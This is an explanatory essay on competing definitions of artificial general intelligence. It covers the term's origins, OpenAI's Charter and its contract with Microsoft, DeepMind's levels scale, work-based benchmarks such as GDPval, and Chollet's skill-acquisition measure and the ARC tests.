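# Artificial general intelligence as human-level general reasoning, and how it differs from superintelligence

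## What do people mean by "artificial general intelligence"?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI that can handle many kinds of task, roughly as a person can, rather than only the kind it was built for. No more exact definition is generally accepted, and the lack of one began to matter in September 2026. When OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, its president Greg Brockman told reporters "I do think we're there", according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra As AI Race Intensifies*. Within a week Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said "AGI has arrived", as Revell reported in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026).

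Whether they were right depends on what they meant by AGI, and Brockman, at least, did not define it precisely. Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reported that he left users to decide whether Astra qualifies. At the same briefing, he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". When someone asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he answered that the term no longer had any contractual effect (an earlier agreement with Microsoft had depended on it) and that it was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes the exchange and concludes that AGI has become a marketing term. According to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said something similar days before.

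Yet OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". According to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*, this means that a system must be capable across different kinds of work and do the work without a person directing every step. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, gives OpenAI's definition differently, as systems that are generally smarter than humans. These definitions set different standards. A machine could beat most people at reasoning problems and still be unable to do most jobs, because it can't keep working on long projects or has no hands.

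### Where the term came from

Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland, used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security. He meant machines that would "rival or surpass the human brain" in speed and complexity, could acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and could be used in nearly any industrial or military operation that otherwise needs a human mind. (The full passage appears in *AGI*, a briefing by METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do.) His examples included managing a mine or a factory, flying an aeroplane and planning a battle. He cared whether the machine could replace a person in all of these jobs.

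The AI researcher Ben Goertzel put the term into circulation through a book title, years before he learned of Gubrud's paper. Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that "in 2002 or so" he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a volume on approaches to powerful AI, "with broad capabilities at the human level and beyond". Their provisional title was "Real AI", which Goertzel knew would be controversial, so he emailed friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded the laboratory DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel did not love it, but he liked the other suggestions less. He remembers the book coming out in 2005, though it is usually cited as 2007. Someone pointed him to Gubrud's paper only some years after the emails, so the phrase seems to have two independent origins.

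Goertzel and Pennachin could have used "strong AI", which the futurist Ray Kurzweil was already using for much the same idea. But the philosopher John Searle had used that term for the hypothesis that a system which behaves as if it has a mind really has one, and Goertzel and Pennachin wanted a term for abilities. They also objected that the opposite of "strong" is "weak", and it seemed silly, and rude to the engineers, to apply "weak" to a system like Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997.

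The complaint about Deep Blue is the clearest evidence of what AGI was originally contrasted with. By 2002 Deep Blue had already outdone every living human at chess, but it lacked breadth. Early writing on AGI therefore contrasted the field with "narrow AI", meaning programs that do only one thing, such as play chess, diagnose diseases or drive cars. To count as general, a machine had to be useful in more than one area, but it did not have to be better than people.

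However, "rival or surpass" and "human level and beyond" set no upper limit, and Gubrud and Goertzel treated human ability as the minimum. A vastly superhuman machine therefore fits the earliest sources' use of "AGI", but a writer who defines AGI as such a machine wrongly excludes the rest of the range.

Goertzel has reservations about his own term too. He likes that it recalls the "g factor", the general ability that IQ tests are supposed to measure, but he thinks "general" is an overstatement, since any real system will be better at some problems than at others. "Intelligence" is also imprecise. Legg and the theorist Marcus Hutter once collected more than 70 definitions of it.

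### The working vocabulary

Goertzel addressed the problem with "general" by treating generality as a matter of degree. In a 2010 paper, he formally defined a system's generality and its intelligence as different quantities. Most later writers make the same distinction between generality, meaning how many kinds of task a system can do, and performance, meaning how well it does each of them.

Performance and generality do not have to go together. IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* lists systems with extreme performance and almost no generality, among them Deep Blue and AlphaFold, a program that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence better than any human scientist can. The chatbots of the early 2020s, by contrast, would attempt nearly anything in text but in most fields did it less well than a typical skilled person. Hardly anyone thinks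 AlphaFold has a better claim to be called AGI than ChatGPT, though it would if the term meant only very high performance.

A "human-level" AGI is about as capable as a single human across most cognitive tasks, however it works internally. A "human-like" system works by processes that resemble human thought. A program that reviewed contracts as accurately as a lawyer, but by computations no lawyer performs, would be human-level at that task without being human-like. A faithful simulation of a confused person's thinking would be human-like but not very useful. Gubrud made this distinction in 1997, when he wrote that his systems might be modeled on the brain but did not have to be, and did not have to be conscious either.

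Sounding human is different from both. In the Turing test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a machine passes if judges who converse with it take it for a person. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen found in 2025 that judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of five-minute text conversations. This shows that the model can imitate a person in a short conversation, but not whether it could do a person's job or whether it thinks as a person does.

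Superintelligence (often ASI, for artificial superintelligence) is a system far above human ability across virtually all domains. AlphaFold is superhuman in only one domain, so it is not superintelligent. Some writers use "superintelligence" and "AGI" interchangeably. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article on the US Marine Corps University website, uses them as alternative names for an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive abilities of humans" in every relevant domain. Someone who learned the term "AGI" from Goertzel would take Brockman to be making a much smaller claim than someone who learned it from this article would, and might well agree with him.

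The last basic term is jaggedness, which means an uneven profile, superhuman at some tasks and below ordinary people at others. People are uneven too, but less so. Someone who does well on one kind of mental test tends to do well on others, a pattern the g factor describes, so an employer can learn something about a candidate's general ability from a single hard exam. That inference is much weaker for machines. Deep Blue's skill at chess was no evidence that it could do anything else. Astra is far broader, but according to Business Standard it scored 100% on a test of writing software exploits and 41.4% on a test of automating multi-step workflows. The tests use different scales, and no human score is given for the second, so the gap is only suggestive. Still, it shows why one spectacular result cannot settle whether a system is general.

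### Five choices inside every definition

Anyone who defines AGI makes five choices, knowingly or not: which humans are the standard, whether the system must already do the tasks or only be able to learn them, which tasks count, whether strengths can make up for weaknesses, and whether to assess a model alone or with its tools. Each choice can change whether the same system counts as AGI.

Definitions of AGI differ partly in their reference human, the person or group whose ability sets the standard. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a scale of AGI whose lowest level, "Emerging", requires a system to match unskilled people at a broad range of non-physical tasks. They placed ChatGPT at that level, making it an "Emerging AGI". METR, for its own purposes, reserves the term "AGI" for AI that automates the vast majority of non-physical work at an expert's standard, including months-long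 projects. The ChatGPT of 2023 fell far short of that. A definition can set a still higher standard by requiring AI to match the best human at each task, which no actual person could do because nobody is the best at everything.

A less obvious distinction is between doing tasks and being able to learn them. Imagine a system that drafts contracts, tax returns and software to a professional standard but cannot pick up any task that its training left out. Compare it with a school-leaver who can do none of these things today but could learn any of them in a few years. The system counts as AGI if the term means performing the tasks, whereas a machine with the school-leaver's abilities would count instead if it means being able to master new ones. Judging by current performance is awkward for a standard named after human ability, because people had to learn most of what they can do at work. But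 an employer or a government worried about jobs will care about what the system does now, and an unused capacity to learn is harder to check.

The choice of tasks matters most for systems without bodies. Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, once proposed testing whether a machine could walk into an unfamiliar American home and make a cup of coffee. A system that did every desk job in the country as well as an expert, but had no robot to control, would fail Wozniak's test and pass METR's. Its status under OpenAI's Charter would depend on whether desk work makes up most of the work that people pay for. Caring for one's own children or settling a quarrel between friends would not count, because nobody pays for these tasks.

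Whether a system with uneven abilities counts as human-level depends on how its scores are combined. Suppose a system scores twice as high as the reference human on six tasks out of ten and half as high on the other four. Its average is (6 × 2 + 4 × 0.5) / 10 = 1.4 times the human score, so it passes if strengths may offset weaknesses. It also passes if it only has to beat the human on a majority of tasks, but it fails if it has to match the human on every one. Which rule is sensible depends on the use. An average suits someone estimating total output, but an employer who wants to leave the system alone with a whole job has to consider its worst task, since a job often stops at a step the system can't do.

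Setting the definitions side by side shows how much their wording leaves open.

| Definition | Reference human | Do or learn | Tasks that count | Room for weak spots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gubrud, 1997 | "The human brain", no particular person | Both | Industrial and military operations | Little ("essentially any phase") |
| OpenAI's Charter, 2018 | "Humans", unspecified | Do | Economically valuable work | A lot ("most") |
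| OpenAI's definition in Constantin | "Humans", unspecified | Unspecified | Unspecified | Unspecified |
| METR's working definition | Experts | Do | Non-physical work | Some ("the vast majority") |

None of the four settles whether to judge a model alone or together with its harness, the software that feeds it inputs, keeps its memory and carries out its actions. The choice can change the result, as Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 show. In this test from the non-profit ARC Prize, an AI agent enters a game-like environment it has never seen, receives no instructions, and has to work out the rules and the goal. Human testers solve essentially all of these environments. Business Standard reports that Astra scored 62.7% under ARC Prize's standard set-up and 99.9% under another that let the same model keep its internal reasoning from one move to the next. If the bar is to match the human testers,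 Astra meets it only under the second set-up.

There is a reasonable case for each way of scoring. The standard set-up treats every company's model alike, which makes it suitable for comparing models. But a person playing an unfamiliar game remembers what she just tried, so taking that memory away from the machine seems an odd way to test whether it is as capable as she is. Still, the more of the work the harness does, the less we can learn from the score about how the model would perform in a setting nobody had prepared for it. ARC Prize does not treat even the higher score as proof of AGI, because its environments, unlike the real world, are closed and rule-bound.

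## How do definitions based on work and task performance set the bar?

Paid jobs are messier than games, and most need several abilities at once, so they are an obvious test for a machine. In 2005 Nils Nilsson, one of AI's founding researchers, proposed replacing the Turing test with an "employment test". To pass, AI programs would have to perform the jobs people ordinarily do, and the fraction of those jobs they could do acceptably would measure progress. Foresight Institute's *Robo habilis* reproduces Nilsson's sample of jobs, which he took from an American employment listing. It includes computer programmer, paralegal and geographer, but also roofer's helper, dishwasher, home health aide and marriage counsellor. Nilsson expected colleagues to object that nobody would ever automate all of these jobs. He answered that "humans do all of those things", so human-level AI must do them too.

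Nilsson did not require machines to actually take the jobs, only to be capable of automating them, according to *What is AGI?* (2013) from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit. One of his reasons was that many present jobs will probably vanish anyway, as making buggy whips did. MIRI suggested turning the idea into a test by listing the economically important jobs and setting a vocational exam for each, such as the written and driving exams for a truck driver's licence.

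No living person could pass all those exams, but MIRI defended the test as a measure of human-level ability. It argued that many unusually skilled people could pass nearly any one of them after a lifetime of training, and that a machine that learned as well as a person, but faster and without sleep, could do all the training. This argument makes the employment test partly a test of learning, but it doesn't cover a machine that passes every exam because its makers prepared it for each one.

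### The wording of OpenAI's Charter

OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. This resembles Nilsson's test, but almost every term in the definition sets the bar differently.

The Charter gives no figure for how much supervision a "highly autonomous" system can need, and OpenAI's leaders have not always kept the autonomy condition. In *The OpenAI Mission*, a post announcing the company's new legal structure, Brockman and Sutskever wrote "automated systems" instead, a term that would also cover a payroll program. Another company page, *Our vision for the future of AGI*, omits both autonomy and work, and is the source of the "generally smarter than humans" version that journalists sometimes quote.

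"Outperform" sets a higher bar than Nilsson did, since he required only that the machine's work be acceptable. It also doesn't specify whom the machine has to beat, or at what. A translation system might be worse than a professional translator, better than the average bilingual person, and a thousand times cheaper than either. Whether it outperforms humans depends on which people we compare it with, and on whether we compare quality or price.

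The word "most" is also ambiguous, because work can be measured by pay or by the number of workers. Suppose an economy has 60 manual workers earning $30,000 a year and 40 desk workers earning $100,000. A system that outperforms all the desk workers but none of the manual workers covers 69% of the wages ($4 million out of $5.8 million) but only 40% of the workers. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) describes a test that uses pay, the "Economic Turing Test" proposed by Ben Mann, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. An AI passes for a given job if an employer hires it on the strength of its work without knowing that it is an AI. Mann would say that "transformative AI", the term he prefers to AGI, has arrived when AI can pass for half of all jobs, weighted by pay.

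Whether a system without a body qualifies can also depend on whether physical work counts. OpenAI closed its robotics research division in 2021, and the Google DeepMind paper "Levels of AGI" interprets this as a sign that the company did not mean to include physical work. The closure is weak evidence, because companies close divisions for many reasons, and OpenAI's definition does not exempt physical work.

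These ambiguities matter because OpenAI's Charter attaches a promise to the definition. OpenAI commits to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. If OpenAI reads "most economically valuable work" to include physical jobs such as roofing, it will think the trigger is much further off than if it counts only desk work. The Charter names nobody outside OpenAI who could overrule its reading.

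### AGI as a contract term

For several years, a lot of money also depended on the definition. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. According to Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would lapse under the agreement once OpenAI achieved AGI. OpenAI therefore stood to gain from an early declaration of AGI, and Microsoft from a late one.

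The Charter's wording was too loose to settle such a dispute, and in December 2024 the news site The Information reported that a 2023 agreement had added a profit threshold. As Willison quotes the report, AGI would be achieved only when OpenAI had systems with "the ability to generate" the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* summarises the same report as requiring that the systems both outperform humans at most commercially valuable work and generate the $100 billion. The companies had not disclosed the contract, so we have only the reporters' account.

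The difference between those summaries affects when a system would count as AGI. If the systems only need the ability to earn the money, someone has to estimate what they could earn. If they have to earn it, a machine that could do every job on Earth would not be AGI until it had done so. OpenAI was losing money at the time and did not expect an annual profit before 2029. Fletcher and Khan add that it isn't clear what it means for an AI to "generate" profit. If ordinary product income counts, they argue, the threshold amounts to a period of time during which Microsoft benefits. They also think such a threshold can create an incentive to delay and to be vague about what a system can do, even when the technology hasn't changed.

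Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and later sued it, has by contrast claimed in court filings that GPT-4 and two of its successors were already a form of AGI.

In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft announced a new agreement that required an independent expert panel to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (OpenAI, 2025). The announcement gave no criterion for the panel to apply. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless then make it the linchpin* noted that Altman had called AGI "not a super useful term" two months earlier.

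The panel had little time to act. On February 27, 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a joint statement with Microsoft. In Microsoft's copy, the companies state that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it "remains the same". They amended the agreement again on April 27, and the lists of new terms that OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft (2026) published do not mention AGI.

| What Microsoft receives | October 2025 terms | April 2026 terms |
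|---|---|---|
| Licence to models and products | Through 2032, exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, not exclusive |
| Access to OpenAI's models through Azure, Microsoft's cloud | Exclusive until AGI | Products ship first on Azure, but OpenAI may use any cloud |
| Share of OpenAI's revenue | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a cap |
| Rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | Not mentioned |

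The revenue payments now continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison takes that phrase to mean that the clause is dead, "as far as I can tell", and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* says outright that it is gone. The companies' announcements don't say so, and they don't mention the research rights, but this reading fits Brockman's remark in September that the term no longer had any contractual effect. Over seven years the partners tried a phrase, then reportedly a sum of money, then a panel of experts, and ended up with calendar dates. This is fairly good evidence that the Charter's definition cannot work as a contract term, but not that it is useless for other purposes, since many useful ideas, such as health, would make terrible contract terms.

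### A scale instead of a threshold

A single threshold makes this kind of dispute likely because a system either meets it or doesn't. Google DeepMind's 2023 scale, on which ChatGPT counted as an "Emerging AGI", instead rates systems on two dimensions, performance and generality (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2024, *Position*). Each level of performance has a narrow version, for a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, and a general version, for a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

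| Level | Performance required | Narrow example | General systems, September 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | People doing the work through a computer |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Voice assistants such as Siri | None |
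| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, which corrects spelling and grammar | None |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold | None (this would be superintelligence) |

From level 2 upwards, a system is compared with people who already have the relevant skill. Its English prose, for instance, is compared only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. The median of that group is well above the median of all adults, so "Competent" is a harder standard than it sounds.

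A general system is rated at the level it reaches on most tasks, though it may do better on some. The chatbots of September 2023 were already Competent at short essays and simple coding, but they were rated "Emerging AGI" because they were only Emerging at most tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right. These ratings are now out of date, and they were approximate even then because no standard set of tasks existed to check them against.

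Morris and colleagues also apply the scale to older definitions. They think that "Competent AGI" best matches many of them and that OpenAI's Charter is closer to "Exceptional AGI". That is a strict reading of the Charter. If "outperform humans" means beating the typical worker in each occupation, level 2 is nearly enough, and level 2 is far below the 99th percentile.

They also leave autonomy out of the definition and describe it on a separate six-level scale, because a very capable system could work as a tool under a person's full control, and its designers might prefer that for safety. Like Nilsson, they count what a system could do, even if law or custom keeps it out of the workplace. A bad interface can also make a system perform worse in practice than it could. They judged the image generator DALL-E 2 to be Expert in principle but perhaps only Competent in practice, because most users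 could not write the prompts that brought out its best work.

Superintelligence, the top level of the scale, outperforms all humans at a wide range of tasks. It might also do things no person can, such as decoding thoughts from brain signals. But a system that was only slightly better than the best human at each task would technically qualify, and most writers on superintelligence have something more capable in mind.

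The scale's main weakness is its treatment of generality, which Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), criticize as all or nothing. The scale has five grades of performance above zero, but it classes a system as either narrow or general. A program that handles law, medicine, engineering and teaching but cannot do original mathematics or pick up on social cues is far broader than one that handles only the work of a law office, yet the scale has no intermediate step to record the difference. Morris and colleagues concede part of the problem. They don't say which tasks make up the general range or what share of them a system must master, only that the share will probably be very high and below 100%. It is fairly easy to show that a system is not general, by finding ordinary tasks it can't do. To show that it is general, they want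 a test to which examiners keep adding new tasks until the remaining failures are too odd to matter. Nobody had built such a test when they wrote, and they did not offer one.

### Putting numbers on paid work

Two tests from the autumn of 2025 measure something close to what Nilsson and the Charter describe, but their first results differed greatly.

OpenAI published GDPval in September 2025. Its 1,320 tasks come from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to American GDP, and are mainly work that can be done at a computer. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. A typical task includes reference files, requires a legal brief, spreadsheet, slide deck or nursing care plan, and would take an expert about seven hours. Other experts in the same occupation compare the AI's product with a human professional's, without knowing which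 is which, and judge whether the AI's is better, worse or as good. The best model at launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons. OpenAI reported 70.9% for its own GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

Because ties count in the model's favour, a model as good as the professionals would score above 50%. For example, if two equally good professionals tied in a fifth of their comparisons, each would win 40% and score 60%.

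The Remote Labor Index, released in October 2025 by the non-profit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, tests AI systems on 240 whole freelance projects, including architectural drawings, video animation, product design and small video games. A human freelancer had completed each project for pay. The average project took about 29 hours, though half took less than 12. Evaluators compare the AI's files with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least equally good. The best system in the first round, an agent called Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Around the turn of the year, the top score was still under 5%.

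Task length partly explains how AI can be about as good as a professional on one test and almost useless on the other. If a 29-hour project is treated as four seven-hour tasks in a row, each with a 47.6% chance of going well, the chance that all four go well is 0.476⁴, or about 5%. This estimate is crude, because losing a comparison is not the same as failing and failures aren't independent, but it is close to the first results. (METR's time horizon measures the effect of length directly.) With the December figure of 70.9%, the same calculation gives about 25%, several times the score any system had reached by then, so something other than length must explain the rest of the gap.

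The difference in scores probably comes from the kind of work tested. GDPval leans towards documents, which language models produce easily, and gives the model most of what it needs in a single request. The freelance projects often require specialised software, and the evaluators must be able to open, watch or play the result. A paying client would probably reject an animation whose character changes appearance halfway through, even if the rest was done well. Neither test includes physical work, or the long back-and-forth with clients that takes up much of a freelancer's week. So headlines that AI matches experts at economically valuable work and headlines that it can do almost none of it may both report their tests correctly. None of these scores comes from the models of autumn 2026, so we can't use them to judge whether Astra meets the Charter's definition. They do show that the answer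 will depend heavily on which work we sample.

### Is paid work the right yardstick?

Even a perfect sample of today's jobs might mislead, because work changes as people automate it. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, writing for the OECD, warns that a new technology often transforms a whole process instead of simply doing what people did before. Measuring whether AI has human-level abilities may then be irrelevant to predicting how useful it will be. Google, for example, made driving easier for its early self-driving cars by mapping nearly every road in advance with high precision, so the cars could do a driver's work without a driver's general ability to cope. MIRI observed that an AI scientist of the 1960s might well have taken such a car for a sign of AGI, since driving means acting quickly in a complicated and uncertain world.

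MIRI generalised the point with an imaginary "Kludge AI", which bundles the best narrow programs into one system. With enough programs, it might take over a large part of the economy, but it still might not be able to solve an unfamiliar problem or apply what it learned in one field to another. If enough paid work is predictable, a system can meet a definition based on work without much general reasoning.

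Pay is also a poor guide to how much thinking a job takes. Wages depend on how scarce a skill is, and automation can change that scarcity without much changing the job's mental demands. In Stanford HAI's *Assessing the real impact of automation on jobs*, the economist David Autor uses taxi drivers as an example. Between 2000 and 2020, as Uber and automation made the job easier to enter, their wages stagnated while employment rose by 249%. Proofreaders' wages, by contrast, rose. A definition that weights tasks by pay would count these wage changes as changes in how much intelligence the work takes. And as Morris and colleagues note, emotional intelligence or artistic creativity may have no well-defined economic value, though some of it does reach the market through books, films or good management.

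Outperforming people at a job does not necessarily mean replacing them. The Foresight Institute cites the principle of comparative advantage, under which trade with people can still be worthwhile even if machines are better at everything, as long as the machines' advantage is larger at some tasks than at others. People would then have something to trade, but they might not earn enough from it to live on. The same piece quotes the economist Robin Hanson on machines that do almost all jobs for less than it costs a person to live.

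Defenders of these definitions can accept most of this. A labour ministry has to plan for paralegals losing their jobs whether the cause is a general reasoner or a bundle of narrow programs. It can also observe hiring, wages and finished work far more easily than reasoning. Morris and colleagues similarly argue for focusing on capabilities rather than inner processes. They find the question of whether a machine can think interesting, but say that what it can do is easier to measure and matters more for judging its impact.

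This reply works well for employment policy, and it explains why Nilsson was right to ask whether machines could automate jobs, rather than wait until they had. By the time the effects appear in wage statistics, it is late to prepare for them. The reply works less well for predicting what a system will do next. A collection of narrow programs and a machine that can learn any job might get the same score on every occupation in today's economy, but only the machine that can learn would be ready for an occupation that doesn't exist yet.

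## What does it mean to define AGI by reasoning and learning instead of by skills?

Some researchers take "general" to mean being ready for an unfamiliar job. They would call a system AGI if it could work out what to do about a problem it doesn't already know how to solve.

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, defines AGI by reasoning and learning instead of by skills. A commenter under the LessWrong post *If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks* summarises his view as "not knowing how to do something, and then being able to figure it out", in contrast to knowing how to do lots of things. According to Byrnes's FAQ, *Artificial General Intelligence*, a future AGI could, for example, invent new science and technology from scratch, or steer a remote-controlled robot with great skill after very little practice. Given some seed capital, it could found a company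 as skilfully as the most competent human chief executive who works only online. When he wrote the FAQ, Byrnes thought that no such AI existed, and that ChatGPT was definitely not an example.

The company example also demands a high level of ability. Most people could not run a company that well, yet they work out unfamiliar things every week, such as how to get home when the trains stop. The LessWrong post agrees with Byrnes that AGI is about solving new problems, but objects that he requires the ability at the level of a human genius. One can accept Byrnes's account of which ability matters and still require much less of it.

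Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, starts from evolution instead. In *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), he uses "general intelligence" for whatever lets human brains do astrophysics or category theory (a very abstract branch of mathematics), although natural selection never favoured anyone for being good at either. If every science required its own inborn abilities, humans could not do astrophysics. The brain must therefore have some ability that carries over to subjects evolution never prepared it for, and an AGI in Bensinger's sense would have that ability too.

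François Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, begins with much the same observation but draws a more cautious conclusion. Chollet, who was then a researcher at Google, compares minds with bodies. Human bodies evolved for running on the East African savanna, yet people swim across lakes and climb Everest. They still couldn't live on Venus or at the bottom of the sea. Human thinking, he argues, is broad and limited in the same way. People are good at finding the shortest route through a small set of points, but they do much worse when they have to find the longest one. He concludes that a mind is general only over some range of tasks, and that AI researchers should use the human range. (The Legg-Hutter score, which averages performance over all computable environments, takes the opposite approach.)

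Researchers who share this picture disagree about whether generality comes in degrees. *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, another forum essay, argues that some important abilities are all or nothing. One of its examples is Turing-completeness, the ability to run any program given enough memory. A computer either has this ability or lacks it, and even a very simple design can have it. Chollet considers general intelligence a spectrum. So did a reader of Byrnes's FAQ, who objected that more memory, more senses, a robot body and better reasoning would gradually turn today's chatbots into something like a new intelligent species. One good test might detect generality if it is all or nothing, but measuring degrees of it requires a scale, such as the one Chollet proposed.

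### Chollet's measure of intelligence

When a person plays chess very well, we can infer that she is intelligent. Nobody is born knowing chess, so she must have used a more general ability to learn it. In 1973 the AI pioneer Allen Newell hoped that progress on chess programs would bring progress on thinking in general, but engineers found shortcuts that worked only for chess.

Chollet describes two ways to give a program skill without any ability to generalise. Engineers can write the knowledge into the program, as they did with Deep Blue, or supply enormous amounts of training data. He imagines a program that stores a vast number of situations from a video game, each with the right move, and handles a new situation by copying the move from the most similar stored one. With enough stored situations, the program could master the game, but it would be no closer to playing a different one.

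Chollet therefore defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency: how well a system turns what it already knows, and the practice it gets, into new skills. In simplified form, his formula is:

Intelligence = average over tasks of [value × skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)]

Value is a weight for how much we care about the task, and skill is the level of performance a system must reach. Chollet quantifies the other terms using algorithmic complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given output. The solution to a task is the shortest program that performs it well enough.

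Priors are the share of the solution that the system contains before it starts to learn. Knowledge that is irrelevant to the task barely counts. Experience is the relevant information that the system receives during practice, also measured as a share of the solution. Repeated information counts again only if the system has not yet absorbed it, so a slow learner accumulates a large amount of experience.

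Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution still missing after we combine the system's priors with the simplest program that gets everything right in training. It is zero if what worked in training also works in the test. The full formula also averages over the courses of training that could bring the system to the required skill, so a system that learns the task only some of the time scores lower.

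Suppose two systems reach the same score on a new game, one after 10 tries and the other after 10,000. Suppose also that value and skill are 1 for both, each system starts with a tenth of the solution (priors of 0.1), the generalisation difficulty is 0.4, and each try offers relevant information worth 0.05 of the solution. The fast learner scores 0.4 ÷ (0.1 + 10 × 0.05), or about 0.67. The slow learner misses most of the information in each try, so it encounters that information again on the next. It scores 0.4 ÷ (0.1 + 10,000 × 0.05), or about 0.0008. By this measure, the fast learner is more than 800 times as intelligent, even though both play equally well.

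Now suppose the fast learner's makers had trained it beforehand on thousands of similar games. Its priors might be 0.9, its ten tries might add only 0.05, and the generalisation difficulty might fall to 0.05. Its score would then drop to 0.05 ÷ (0.9 + 0.05), or about 0.05. An observer would still see the same ten tries, so to measure intelligence in Chollet's sense, we need to know what knowledge a system started with as well as how quickly it learned.

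That is a serious practical problem, because no general method exists for computing algorithmic complexity and AI companies rarely disclose everything they train on. Chollet offers the formula as a guide for research and for building tests, not as the one true definition of intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence*, a 2024 discussion of his paper in dialogue form, accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that everything people mean by the word reduces to it.

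The doubt seems reasonable. A system that came with every solution built in would score zero, because it would have nothing left to generalise. Chollet accepts this, and says that a program that only records an engineer's solution is no more intelligent than a piece of paper with a proof written on it. A hospital that needs a correct diagnosis wouldn't care whether the system had generalised, but Chollet never meant to measure how useful a system is today.

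### The ARC tests

Chollet could not calculate his formula for real systems, so he built a test meant to hold its main terms fixed. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of 1,000 small puzzles. Each shows about three pairs of coloured grids. In every pair, the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The rule might be to complete a symmetrical pattern, or to count the shapes and copy the most common one. The test-taker then sees one more starting grid and has three attempts to produce the matching result, with every cell correct.

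The design follows from the formula. Chollet controlled priors by using only ideas that he thought people have from very early in life, such as that objects persist, that small collections can be counted and that shapes can be rotated. He limited experience by giving only a few examples of each rule. He made every puzzle different and kept 200 private so that developers couldn't prepare answers. His human baseline was weak, though, because it established only that at least one of three people with high IQs had solved each puzzle.

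The winner of the first public competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private puzzles with a program that tried huge numbers of combinations of hand-written steps. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a technical report from ARC Prize, which Chollet co-founded, gives 53.5% as the best competition result of 2024. OpenAI's o3 was one of the first models to reason at length before answering. In December 2024, about five years after ARC-AGI-1 was released, o3's most expensive configuration scored 87.5%.

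ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It has the same format, but a puzzle may combine several rules or apply them in sequence, and people take about five minutes per puzzle instead of 30 seconds. More than 400 untrained people helped calibrate it. ARC Prize (2025) reported that at least two people solved each puzzle within two attempts. It also reported that reasoning models at the time scored in single digits and models without a reasoning step scored 0%. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached 90.4%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

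Those gains probably overstate how much better the models had become at learning. In *ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize explains that a developer can have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning. The model then starts the test with strong priors and has little left to work out. ARC Prize believes this happened, intentionally or not. As evidence, it cites Google's Gemini 3, which used the correct numbers for the puzzles' colours although the prompt never mentioned ARC or explained the numbering.

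ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with the unexplained games that Astra played. Each game takes place on a 64×64 grid and offers at most seven kinds of action, including clicking on a cell and undoing a move. Each level builds on what the player learned in earlier ones. Of the 135 games, 110 are private, and ARC Prize deliberately made them unlike the public ones.

To set a human baseline, ARC Prize paid members of the public in San Francisco to play games they had never seen. Ten people tried each candidate game, and it qualified only if at least two of them finished every level. The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that somebody solved each one, not that a typical person solves them all. The baseline for each level is roughly the median number of actions among the people who completed it. This is somewhat better than the ordinary tester's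 performance, because it excludes people who gave up.

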